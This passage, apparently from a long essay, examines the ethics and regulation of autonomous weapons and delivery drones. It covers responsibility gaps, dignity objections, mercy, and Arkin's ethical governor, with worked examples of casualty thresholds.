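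These rules let the authorities punish someone who attaches a gun to a drone for a video, before anyone gets hurt. They probably do little to deter someone planning a murder, since murder already carries far heavier penalties.

Export controls mostly classify drones by how much they can carry and how far. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among 35 governments, applies its strictest controls to unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, armed or not. The MK30 carries a little over 2 kilograms for about 12 kilometres, far below both thresholds. The thresholds are high because governments created the regime to stop the spread of aircraft and missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. They are a poor measure of the danger from small drones, which both sides in Ukraine have used to kill people with loads of a few kilograms.

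American law fills part of the gap. The United States lists armed drones as munitions, so exporters need the State Department's permission to sell them. Many civilian drones come under the Commerce Department's rules, which can require a licence because of the buyer or the intended use. Directive 3000.09 requires officials to approve foreign sales of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems through the Pentagon's existing procedures for protecting technology. These controls would not detect a buyer who ordered cargo drones for a farm and gave them to a militia a month later.

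### Is ordinary safety oversight enough?

The FAA treats delivery drones as a matter of aviation safety. In a statement quoted by Drone News Africa (2026), the agency said of the arrangement that lets Zipline and Wing share airspace over Dallas that "the industry manages the airspace with rigorous FAA safety oversight". The delivery companies have an obvious interest in the same approach. Even the private pilots' association, which wants the FAA to slow down, objects to the risk of collisions and not to any military use.

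There are good reasons for this view. A delivery company has no use for software that picks people to attack. It also keeps its drones, unlike a shop that sells them. Gil reports that after an MK30 hit a cable and crashed while climbing from a garden near Detroit in November, Amazon's team reached the site within ten minutes and later took the drone away. Someone who wanted a drone for an attack would usually find it easier to buy one than to capture one of Amazon's. Some safety measures also help with security. The proposed Part 108 covers cybersecurity and access to launch sites, which should make it harder for an outsider to tamper with a fleet.

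Ordinary oversight has gaps even in the safety matters it is meant to cover. In September 2026, DroneXL asked Wing what its drones do if they lose lift, given that the company's FAA filings mention no parachute. Wing had not replied by late November. People who live under the routes can reasonably expect an answer, though it would concern falling aircraft rather than attacks.

The opposite worry is that cheap autonomous drones could let almost anyone carry out an attack. In 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter predicting that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They argued that because such weapons need no rare materials, the weapons would reach black markets and terrorists once armies mass-produced them. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia fits part of this prediction, because drones of its kind carried cheap civilian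 computers.

The argument is weaker when applied to parcel delivery. The letter's signatories feared a military arms race, and a state at war sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia. Delivery companies do contribute to some extent, since their orders lower the price of sensors and batteries and their engineers learn to fly large fleets without pilots. But phones, cars and hobby drones created much of the market for these parts, and armies now buy drones in the millions. Halting deliveries in Phoenix would do very little to keep the technology from a terrorist group.

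The second position is still right that aviation safety rules were not designed for deliberate attacks. The FAA can check whether Amazon's software measures altitude correctly, but it cannot stop someone who ignores its rules. Controls on explosives and police work against people who plan attacks are likely to prevent more attacks than stricter certificates for delivery companies.

Delivery fleets could make the police's job harder by making drones a common sight. A drone flying low over a suburb is now unusual enough for people to notice, but if Zipline makes 130,000 deliveries a day in two metropolitan areas, an unfamiliar one will attract much less attention. The FAA already requires most drones to broadcast their identity, mainly so that the authorities can find the operator. As traffic grows, these broadcasts would also help the police pick out a drone that is not sending one, if they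 have enough receivers to check and enough time to respond.

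## Must a person make the decision to kill?

An army has to decide in every attack whom it may harm. Many objections to letting a machine decide this are about the mistakes it would make, and better engineering could answer them. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) observes that opponents increasingly rely on objections that do not depend on what the technology can do. These are harder to assess because they would still apply if the weapon passed every test.

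### Who answers for the deaths?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a combat aircraft under the control of a sophisticated AI. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI has not mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one here. The argument runs as follows:

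1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to blame its programmers or the commander who sent it.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because nobody can punish it.
4. An army may therefore not use such a weapon.

Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for cases like this, in which a machine causes wrongful harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Sparrow thinks these gaps matter because an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Accidents happen with every weapon, but Sparrow objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

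The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers did not predict or encourage. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts holding the commander responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if orders only influence what the machine decides, the commander would go to prison for a decision they did not control.

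Punishing a machine would require making it suffer, in a way that we would regret if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer like that would be a person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person in danger. Sparrow compares less advanced machines to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that no adult fully controls them, but understand too little to be blamed.

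In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) turn the comparison with child soldiers against Sparrow. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries. Simpson and Müller hold the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him unambiguously responsible for the killings. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, just as it is negligent to give a learner driver the car keys and stay at home. By the same reasoning, an officer who releases a machine that might bomb surrendering soldiers is to blame precisely because nobody could control it.

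This deals with reckless commanders, but not with an officer who takes every reasonable care and whose weapon still kills a civilian. For that case Simpson and Müller borrow an idea from engineering. A well-designed bridge may collapse in a once-in-300-years flood, and nobody is to blame for the deaths, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. They call the reliability that a system ought to have its *tolerance level*. For a weapon, public authorities would set this level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it was meant for. Anyone who failed in their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If they all did their part and the weapon still attacked, say, one civilian for every 100 fighters, perhaps nobody would be to blame.

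Simpson and Müller leave part of the responsibility gap open. They accept that some innocent people may die without anyone being at fault, but argue that a weapon can be permissible anyway. That seems right, since careful gunners sometimes kill civilians too, and few people conclude that artillery is always wrong. Sparrow objected to weapons that *typically* leave nobody to blame, and a weapon that met a strict tolerance level would rarely do so.

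Another reply, proposed by Champagne and Tonkens (2015) in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, is that someone accept responsibility for the weapon in advance, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. Since that person would have agreed to it, the arrangement partly meets Sparrow's worry about punishing officers unfairly. But an agreement can make a person liable without making them guilty. A general who took every precaution and went to prison because the weapon failed would have kept a promise, but the relatives of the dead might not feel that the right person had answered to them. The best reason for the arrangement is the practical one that generals who expect to be punished for a failure will ask harder questions before they accept responsibility.

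Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military chain of command can already solve the problem. Adam Mickiewicz University, summarising research by one of its philosophers, is more wary of relying on formal arrangements. It says philosophers have paid too little attention to how real armed forces assign responsibility and to the incentives their commanders face. For instance, the officer who is supposed to investigate a bad strike may have approved the weapon. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, holds that there is no moral gap in responsibility, because leaders who knew or should have known that a weapon was unpredictable are responsible for what it does. It accepts that there may still be a legal gap.

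Sparrow's argument applies to very few weapons so far, if any. Sparrow says that existing weapons are like other long-range weapons that may go astray. Whoever sent the Russian drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is responsible for the three deaths there, however the drone chose its final target. A gap in responsibility would open only if a machine made decisions in a much fuller sense. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that the idea of such a gap is incoherent, because a machine that really made decisions would be responsible for them, and otherwise people remain responsible.

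Requiring human approval might not remove the difficulty either. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer sorts radar contacts into friends and enemies. If the computer is wrong, the pilot still decides to fire but has little chance of deciding well. An officer who approves a building from Maven's list of targets can be in the same position. The argument still has great political force. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on United Nations talks that ended in November without a mandate for a treaty.

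### Does a machine's decision insult the person it kills?

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, was the UN's expert on unlawful killings when he called for a moratorium on these weapons in 2013. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, he warns that robots should perhaps never have the power of life and death over human beings. He told the Human Rights Council that machines lack "morality and mortality", according to JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013). The philosopher Peter Asaro, quoted in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), calls for a ban partly to preserve human dignity.

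Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, sets out their reasoning in detail. For Heyns, the weapon reduces its target to "an object that has to be destroyed", with no chance of appealing to anyone's humanity. Heyns also thinks it harms the dignity of the people in whose name it kills, since they give up the opportunity to make a moral decision. Asaro's point is more about law. The rules of war, unlike the rules of chess, need interpretation, and Asaro takes them to impose a duty on a human being to consider each life before ending it. The core of the argument can be put like this:

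1. Whoever decides to kill a person owes it to that person to grasp what a human life is worth.
2. A machine cannot grasp this.
3. A machine that decides to kill someone therefore wrongs them, even if the target is lawful and a soldier would have made the same choice.

The obvious reply is that artillery shells and mines do not grasp the value of a life either. A soldier killed by shellfire cannot appeal to anyone, and the gunners may never know that the soldier existed. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, points out how open the concept of dignity is. In Sharkey's account, Birnbacher objects to using it as a name for the whole of morality or to express horror. He ties it instead to a short list of individual rights, such as a right not to be severely humiliated and a right to a minimum quality of life. On this view, autonomous weapons could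 violate the dignity of civilians who live in constant dread of them. But remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread, so the violation depends on how an army uses a weapon, not on whether the weapon is autonomous.

Defenders of the argument can answer that the gunner, not the shell, makes the decision, and the gunner can grasp the value of a life. They can also say that the comparison with mines supports their argument. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies, and most governments have agreed to ban them.

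The comparison with artillery is harder to answer. A gunner who fires at a wood decides to attack whoever is in it. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into the same wood, with instructions to attack only armed men, also decides to attack people without knowing who they are. If the gunner's decision shows enough respect for the people it kills, it is hard to see why the commander's does not. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that soldiers who enlist give up their right not to be attacked, but permit only other human beings to attack them, and that no commander can pass this permission on to a machine. This would explain why a machine differs from a gunner, but it assumes a particular contract that no soldier ever signed. One could equally say that soldiers agree to be attacked with any lawful weapon the enemy uses.

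Simpson and Müller think that the sense of insult will fade as people get used to robots. What counts as an insult depends partly on convention, and they note that hardly anyone now considers artillery less respectful than fighting face to face. Their prediction may be right, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because people can get used to things that are wrong.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* points out that there is still no agreed feature that is shared by all autonomous weapons, unique to them and always a violation of dignity. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* adds that a more precise weapon could spare its victims a slow and degrading death, which would count in its favour. Sharkey supports a ban but advises campaigners not to argue for it on grounds of dignity alone, which seems sound advice.

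The argument is more persuasive against attacks that target people for matching a profile, because the attacker then considers a set of features and never the person. But Israeli officers described Lavender as targeting people this way, even though a person approved each strike. Spending twenty seconds checking that a target is a man shows little more regard for his life than letting a machine decide.

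### Can a machine act for moral reasons?

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection that would hold however good the technology became. Their first argument concerns judgement. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), an article on a philosophy blog, restates it in three lines:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can write moral judgement down as a complete set of rules.
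2. People cannot do this.
3. A machine therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.

The three philosophers rely on earlier philosophers such as John McDowell for the claim that rules are never enough. McDowell wrote that, however subtle the code, cases would turn up where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Suppose a rule forbids attacks on anyone who is carrying a wounded person. Fighters learn of the rule and start to carry a comrade with a bandaged head whenever they move mortar shells. The programmers add an exception for people who are also carrying ammunition, but then a medic picks up a wounded soldier who is still wearing his ammunition belt. People who understand why the rule exists can usually tell these cases apart, but it is not obvious that any list of exceptions would.

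The weaker premise is that a machine needs such a list. The blog's objection is that a learned model could pick up moral principles from sample cases, much as image models learn to recognise tanks. Language models can now discuss the case of the medic in detail without having been programmed with a complete moral code. This doesn't show that one would judge well in battle, where its information may be wrong and the enemy is trying to fool it. But that is a question of reliability, and the difficulty of writing rules is not enough to support a claim about what machines can *never* do.

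Their second argument is that deploying a machine to kill would be wrong in one respect even if it made the same choices as a good soldier. Many writers on just war hold that a person who kills must do so with the right intention, and a machine, on this view, does not act for moral reasons at all. To support this, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a racist who joins an army fighting a just war because most of the enemy belong to a group he hates. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets, yet most people would be uneasy about sending him. They argue that if motives matter in his case, they matter for a machine too.

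Part of that unease is about what the racist will do when no one is watching. Much of the unease goes away if we suppose that he will never break a rule. The rest seems to come from his hatred, and a machine does not hate anyone. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* makes a similar point about ordinary troops, who do not always act for the right reasons. It argues that, judged by reasons alone, a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is preferable to soldiers who will probably act for the right one.

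Motives also probably matter little to the victim. A sniper's lawful shot does the same harm to a soldier whether the sniper acted from duty, boredom or a wish to impress the platoon, and a civilian would surely prefer a careful attacker with no motives to a well-meaning one who makes more mistakes. Motives may matter more to the victim's family, who could make much more sense of the death if they learned that an officer thought the attack would save a town than if they learned that the target had scored 87 out of 100. But the officer who sent the weapon also had reasons, and the family can ask for them.

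Purves, Jenkins and Strawser treat their objection as a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that a large enough advantage over human soldiers could outweigh. Their position is therefore much more moderate than a demand for a total ban.

### Mercy and refusal

Soldiers sometimes decline to kill people whom the law allows them to kill. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, recounts that his sniper team was hiding near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan in 2004 when a girl of about five or six walked around their position with some goats. They later realised that she had been reporting their location by radio, and fighters soon arrived. Scharre believes that scouting for the enemy made her a lawful target, yet nobody on the team suggested shooting her. A machine that applied only the law of war might have shot her.

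An army could, and probably should, add a rule against attacking children. But soldiers also spare people in situations that no one thought to write a rule for. The English writer Robert Graves described looking through a telescopic sight in the First World War and seeing a German soldier taking a bath. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to a sergeant, who shot the German.

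The sergeant did nothing unlawful, which shows how little a victim can count on mercy. The freedom that lets soldiers hold their fire also lets them kill out of fear, anger or revenge. In one survey from Iraq, American troops admitted to or reported seeing a number of war crimes that Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls "staggering". An autonomous weapon would not kill for revenge, and it could wait for someone to shoot first because it has no life to protect.

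Nobody knows whether soldiers spare more people out of mercy than they kill out of anger. Crimes leave bodies and sometimes witnesses, but a soldier's decision not to shoot usually leaves no record. Machines would probably reduce both merciful decisions and angry killings, so their net effect on deaths may differ between a disciplined army and a militia that massacres villagers.

Restraint may matter most when soldiers refuse an order or stop their own side. In March 1968 American soldiers murdered hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and had the villagers flown to safety. Obedient machines would not go on a rampage out of anger, but if their commander ordered a massacre, none of them would intervene as Thompson did. Simpson and Müller, who defend autonomous weapons, acknowledge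 that the weapons could undermine efforts to encourage soldiers to refuse to fight in unjust wars.

Engineers could in principle build machines that refuse unlawful orders, using something like the proposed "ethical governor". But a government that wanted to commit atrocities could remove the restriction from every machine at once, whereas it would have to persuade or frighten thousands of soldiers one by one. This is a good reason to worry about a dictator having such machines, but it has less bearing on whether a law-abiding navy should let a ship's gun fire by itself.

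### If machines would kill fewer civilians

All of these objections have a price if the machine is more accurate than the soldiers it would replace. The argument for using it is short:

1. If an army can achieve the same military aim in several ways, it ought to choose the one that is likely to kill the fewest civilians.
2. In some situations, an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would.
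3. In those situations, the army ought to use it, and a ban would cost lives.

Philosophical Disquisitions gives an example in which a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, using the soldier would mean 150 more attacks on the wrong target. Someone who wanted to ban the machine would have to explain to the victims' families why the soldier's moral understanding justified those extra attacks. The law of war already gives some support to this argument, since it requires attackers to consider civilians when choosing weapons.

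The safety of the army's own soldiers also matters. A commander who could send a machine to clear a minefield under fire, but sends a platoon instead, needs a good reason. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that there are strong moral reasons to develop these weapons, even setting aside cost and military rivalry, and that any case for a ban has to outweigh those reasons.

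Simpson and Müller think it matters who bears the risk, so a lower death toll is not enough. A country that sends machines makes its own soldiers safer, while the risk of malfunction falls on civilians on the other side, who never agreed to it. They use an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 are likely to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 deaths. Another nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but makes it five times as high for the remaining million, which leaves 11 deaths. The million at higher risk can reasonably object that the government is sacrificing them for others, even though fewer people die.

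Now suppose a policy eliminates the risk for half the population and halves it for everyone else. About 10 people die, and nobody is worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons could work like this, eliminating the risk to soldiers and reducing the risk to the enemy's civilians. They therefore require that an armed force with such weapons endanger those civilians less than an all-human force would, and that the remaining risk be as low as the technology allows.

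These conditions are demanding, and a weapon can fail to meet them even if it lowers the average risk to civilians. For example, it could make most civilians safer but often mistake farmers in pickup trucks for fighters. The farmers would be in the same position as the unlucky million, so a lower total would not justify the weapon to them. The first condition also applies to the whole force rather than to each strike, so an army could violate it just by attacking much more often.

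Opponents also reply that a machine good at telling civilians from fighters can advise a soldier who makes the final decision. Asaro suggests this, and it is very persuasive where there is time, because the army gets the machine's accuracy and keeps the person's judgement. But it works only if the soldier and machine together do at least as well as the machine alone. A tired officer could make the results worse by overruling correct warnings, or add nothing by approving everything. The officer cannot take part at all if a missile will arrive in ten seconds. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that the right comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using other weapons, since someone always decides where and when to use them.

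Researchers still disagree about whether any machine meets the two conditions on a crowded street. Simpson and Müller cite two roboticists, Ronald Arkin, who expects machines to endanger civilians less than soldiers do, and Noel Sharkey, who expects the opposite. They also concede that the weapons might make governments readier to go to war, which could cancel out any gain in accuracy. So the argument does not yet show that armies have a duty to use autonomous weapons in cities, but it does show that a ban on every such weapon, whatever its record, could lead to more civilian deaths, and that supporters of a ban should say how many they would accept.

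Requiring a person to make the decision often benefits different people from those it harms. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* objects that arguments about distinguishing civilians from fighters imply that machines may kill fighters freely as long as civilians are unharmed. It prefers the principle that only people should make decisions about life and death. But if the machine is more accurate than a person, following that principle protects the dignity of enemy fighters while causing more mistakes, some of which would kill civilians. It is hard to believe that those civilians would agree to this.

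### Better machines and empty targets

Improvements in the technology affect these arguments differently, and several of them are much weaker when the target contains no people.

| Argument | As machines improve | If the target is empty, such as an incoming missile |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will attack the wrong people | Weakens | Applies to mistakes and bystanders |
| Nobody can answer for the deaths | Weakens if machines become more reliable, strengthens if they become more independent | Applies only to accidental deaths |
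| A machine cannot grasp the value of a life | Stays the same, unless machines come to understand it | Does not apply |
| Machines cannot exercise moral judgement | Weakens if they learn to judge well | Applies if people are nearby |
| Machines do not act for the right reasons | Stays the same on its supporters' view | Hardly applies |
| Machines cannot show mercy | Weakens only where armies can foresee the case and write a rule | Does not apply |
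| Machines will not refuse a criminal order | Could strengthen, if better machines replace more soldiers | Applies if the order endangers people |
| More accurate machines save lives | Strengthens | Applies, often strongly |

Rules that allow autonomous attacks only on "objects" would not avoid the harder arguments, because many military objects have people in them. Simpson and Müller think machines could soon identify armoured vehicles and artillery by their heat and shape, and would therefore meet their conditions in some places. A tank usually has a crew of three or four, and the machine would kill them without recognising any of them as a person. If a machine's decision to kill is an insult to the victim, it is as much an insult to the tank crew as to a soldier on foot.

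Even critics seem reluctant to go that far. The Strategy Bridge's example of an easier case is a system that defends a ship against enemy strike aircraft, which normally have pilots. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) also accepts an ethical case for autonomous targeting in some specific circumstances, although he still raises a serious objection based on respect for the enemy. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply with the same title, argues that the difference Sparrow sees between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion.

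The tank and the aircraft are easier cases mainly because the machine is less likely to mistake them for civilian objects, and because their crews are almost certainly combatants. Those reasons concern accuracy, not dignity. Even when a target is empty, someone still has to weigh the risk to any civilians nearby.

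## Can moral and legal rules be written into a weapon?

Armies already teach soldiers how to weigh that risk through legal manuals and rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force. Engineers could put some of the same rules into a weapon's software, which would check them before the weapon fires. This is more modest than writing down all of morality, because the software has to cover only the attacks the weapon can carry out.

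The best-known rules for machines are the three laws that Isaac Asimov invented for his robot stories in the 1940s. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008) points out that armies want robots to kill enemy fighters, which the first law forbids. But the laws would not work even as a ban on killing. Suppose a rocket launcher is about to fire on a town. If a drone destroys the launcher, it kills the crew, and if it does nothing, townspeople die. The first law forbids both and offers no way to choose. It also treats the crew and the townspeople alike, whereas the law of war allows attacks only on the crew.

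### How the ethical governor works

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, started from the law of war instead. With US Army funding, his laboratory designed an *ethical governor*, a software component that blocks any weapon action that breaks coded legal and moral rules. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Other software on the robot proposes an attack, and the governor, which does not look for targets itself, checks the proposal before it reaches the weapon.

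The governor begins its check by turning data from sensors and intelligence reports into short statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". The statement "the target is identified" counts as true only if the recognition software's confidence score reaches a threshold that people set before the mission.

The governor then checks the attack against its prohibitions. Each is a logical formula with its source noted. One amounts to "if the target is identified and is near a cultural landmark, do not attack". Rules from the law of war are stored in permanent memory, and changing them takes special permission under a two-key system. Rules of engagement are stored in temporary memory because they differ from mission to mission. If the attack would break any prohibition, the governor stops it. If a target has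 surrendered or is wounded, the governor also signals friendly forces to take prisoners.

The governor allows force only if no rule forbids it and at least one active rule, such as "attack enemy convoys in this zone", requires it. Otherwise, the robot carries on with its mission without firing. When both conditions are met, the governor has no provision for mercy.

Next, the governor compares the expected harm with the military need. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries different release points, estimating the deaths and the damage to buildings for each. People have scored the need to destroy the target from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a score of 1 justified no collateral damage, a score of 2 a low level, and a score of 5 even a high level. If even the best release point would result in too much damage, the governor tries a less powerful weapon. If no available weapon keeps the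 damage within the limit, it blocks the attack.

An operator can override the governor but has to take responsibility for doing so. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2016) describe a companion program, the responsibility advisor, meant to make clear before a mission who is responsible for the robot's use of force. The system would also send a message to military lawyers for later review. Arkin told the science writer Hyman that this would, with luck, discourage soldiers from illegal attacks.

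### A vehicle near a clinic

Suppose a drone with such a governor finds a vehicle near a clinic. The recognition software classifies the vehicle as a rocket launcher with 91 per cent confidence, above the 90 per cent threshold. The blast would not reach the clinic, so no prohibition applies, and a rule requires attacks on launchers. The software estimates that the attack would kill between 0 and 6 civilians, and the permitted maximum is 2.

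Somebody has to decide which point in the estimated range to compare with the maximum, which is a single number. In this example, the chance of no deaths is 40 per cent, and the chances of one to six deaths are 15, 15, 10, 8, 7 and 5 per cent respectively. The table shows what the governor would do under different choices.

| Number the rule uses | Civilian deaths | Maximum of 0 | Maximum of 2 | Maximum of 5 |
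|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely number | 0 | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Average | 1.72 | Block | Attack | Attack |
| Middle of the range | 3 | Block | Block | Attack |
| Highest number | 6 | Block | Block | Block |

All four numbers come from the same evidence. The law refers to the harm an attacker expects, which suggests something like the average. But a commander who relies on the average here accepts a 30 per cent chance of killing more civilians than the maximum.

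The estimate also leaves out anyone inside the vehicle. If the software's confidence is accurate, there is a 9 per cent chance that the vehicle is not a launcher. It might be a van carrying four people, including a patient on the way to the clinic. Counting them adds 0.36 deaths to the average (9 per cent of four), which raises it from 1.72 to 2.08. The governor now blocks the attack, although only the estimate has changed.

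Somebody also has to choose the maximum number of expected civilian deaths. An officer who has just watched rockets hit a town might set it at 5, and a government that needs local support might set it at 0. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites research, based on leaked documents and testimony, reporting that American forces used a threshold of 30 expected civilian deaths in Iraq in 2003 and 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. Strikes above the threshold needed approval from much higher up, in some cases from the defence secretary or the president, but the threshold was not a legal limit. A programmer who coded 30 as the permitted maximum would be treating a rule about who must approve a strike as a rule about which strikes are allowed.

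### What Arkin's prototype showed

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in a simulation of a drone flying a set route with missiles and 500-pound bombs. The drone's other software tried to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because its rules counted the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings and let the drone drop a bomb there, which might have killed the people in the taxi.

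The demonstrations show that the logic worked when it received correct facts. The simulation supplied the soldiers, the cemetery and the taxi already labelled, and the team made up the figures for each weapon's effects. In a real war, sensors would have to establish all of this. Arkin acknowledged this gap, calling accurate identification in the confusion of battle a major assumption of the research. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes an earlier report in which Arkin described the first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". The Army's grant was $300,000, and Hyman wrote that it was unclear whether the Pentagon meant to use the design.

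### Could machines behave better than soldiers?

Arkin's larger claim is that robots could eventually behave better in war than soldiers do, mainly because a robot has no life to protect and no wish for revenge. In a paper on ethical autonomous systems, Arkin asks whether it is so hard to believe that machines could treat us more humanely on the battlefield than we treat each other. Routledge, which publishes Arkin's book, describes only the first steps towards such robots as within reach.

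Part of the case rests on how badly some soldiers behave. In 2006 a US Army mental health team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. About one in ten reported hitting or kicking non-combatants, or damaging their property, when it was not necessary. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About 45 per cent of the soldiers and 60 per cent of the Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

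These figures are alarming, but they support Arkin's claim only in part. The troops were describing themselves, so some may have hidden what they did. The 45 and 60 per cent may include people who were unsure. "Mistreatment" covered both a broken door and a beating, and the survey did not measure how often troops killed people unlawfully, which is the rate that an armed robot would have to beat. Much of the mistreatment probably happened during house searches and at checkpoints, and an armed drone does neither job. The survey shows that soldiers' conduct could be much better, but it does not show that a robot would behave better, because it did not compare the troops with a machine.

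### Recognising a civilian or a surrender

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and one of Arkin's best-known critics, argues that the hardest part is identifying who is a civilian, which a weapon must do before it can apply any rule. "Do not attack civilians" is easy to code, but the law defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a fighter, and that definition gives no features for a sensor to detect.

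*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the law protects civilians from direct attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. A man digging beside a road may be a lawful target if he is burying a bomb and is protected if he is mending a drain. It can also be hard to tell whether someone is surrendering. Raised hands usually mean that a soldier is giving up, but a badly wounded soldier may be unable to raise them, and a man who kneels may be surrendering, praying or taking aim. People tell the difference from what they know about how others behave, not by checking a list.

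Arkin replies that a robot can wait. If its confidence is too low, the governor blocks the attack, and the robot can move closer or look from another angle without risk to a crew. Soldiers misread people too, and Sharkey's point about definitions has become weaker because learned models do not need a definition and recognise people and objects far better than the software of 2009 did.

But a learned model brings back the unpredictability that the written rules were supposed to remove. An engineer may be able to prove that the governor will never approve an attack on anything labelled "civilian", but that proof doesn't cover whether the label is right. Raising the threshold from 90 to 99 per cent helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which is often not the case in conditions unlike its training images. Sharkey's objection shows that coding the rule is the easy part and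 that most of the protection has to come from the recognition software. It doesn't establish that a machine could never recognise a surrender.

### Comparing deaths with military advantage

Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and Arkin's design does not solve this problem. People score the military need from 1 to 5, and other people decide how much damage each score justifies. The governor software looks up the permitted damage in a table of those decisions, so it only applies a moral judgement that people have already made.

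Officers have no common unit either, yet they still have to decide. A written table has some advantages over an officer's private sense of what is excessive. Lawyers can read it and object to it before the war. It also sets the same limit for every strike, while an officer who lost friends in the morning may accept more civilian deaths that afternoon. If two officers would decide differently about the same launcher, leaving the decision to them does not obviously respect the law better than a published limit would.

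Consistency also has a drawback, because the right answer changes with the circumstances. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) holds that people have to weigh a system's results in the current situation, which will usually involve some form of human control. If someone assigns a score to "launchers" in advance, the weapon applies it both to a launcher that is about to fire and to one that has broken down. Programmers can add a rule for broken-down launchers, but the weapon then has to be able to recognise them.

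A limit per strike also doesn't cap the total. At the pace of the American campaign against Iran, about 340 targets a day, a limit of two civilian deaths per strike would allow up to 680 a day without the governor blocking any attack. Someone could approve that limit without believing that 680 deaths a day are acceptable.

It is therefore safer to use casualty estimates to rule out strikes than to approve them. A rule against any strike expected to kill more than two civilians can prevent some bad decisions, provided that a person still has to judge whether the target is worth even one civilian life.

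### Cases that nobody foresaw

In Arkin's first scenario, the governor blocked the attack, which most people would call the right result, but the basis for it was poor. The funeral was in a cemetery, which was covered by a rule about cultural landmarks. If the mourners had gathered in a field, that rule would not have applied, and the governor might well have allowed the attack.

The opposite mistake, a wrongful attack, is more dangerous. Suppose a rule requires attacks on enemy convoys, and the enemy's trucks are carrying captured soldiers or evacuated villagers. The rule still applies, because the trucks are enemy vehicles in the permitted zone and the people who wrote the rule did not consider passengers. The governor's cautious default only blocks attacks that no rule requires, so it would not stop this one.

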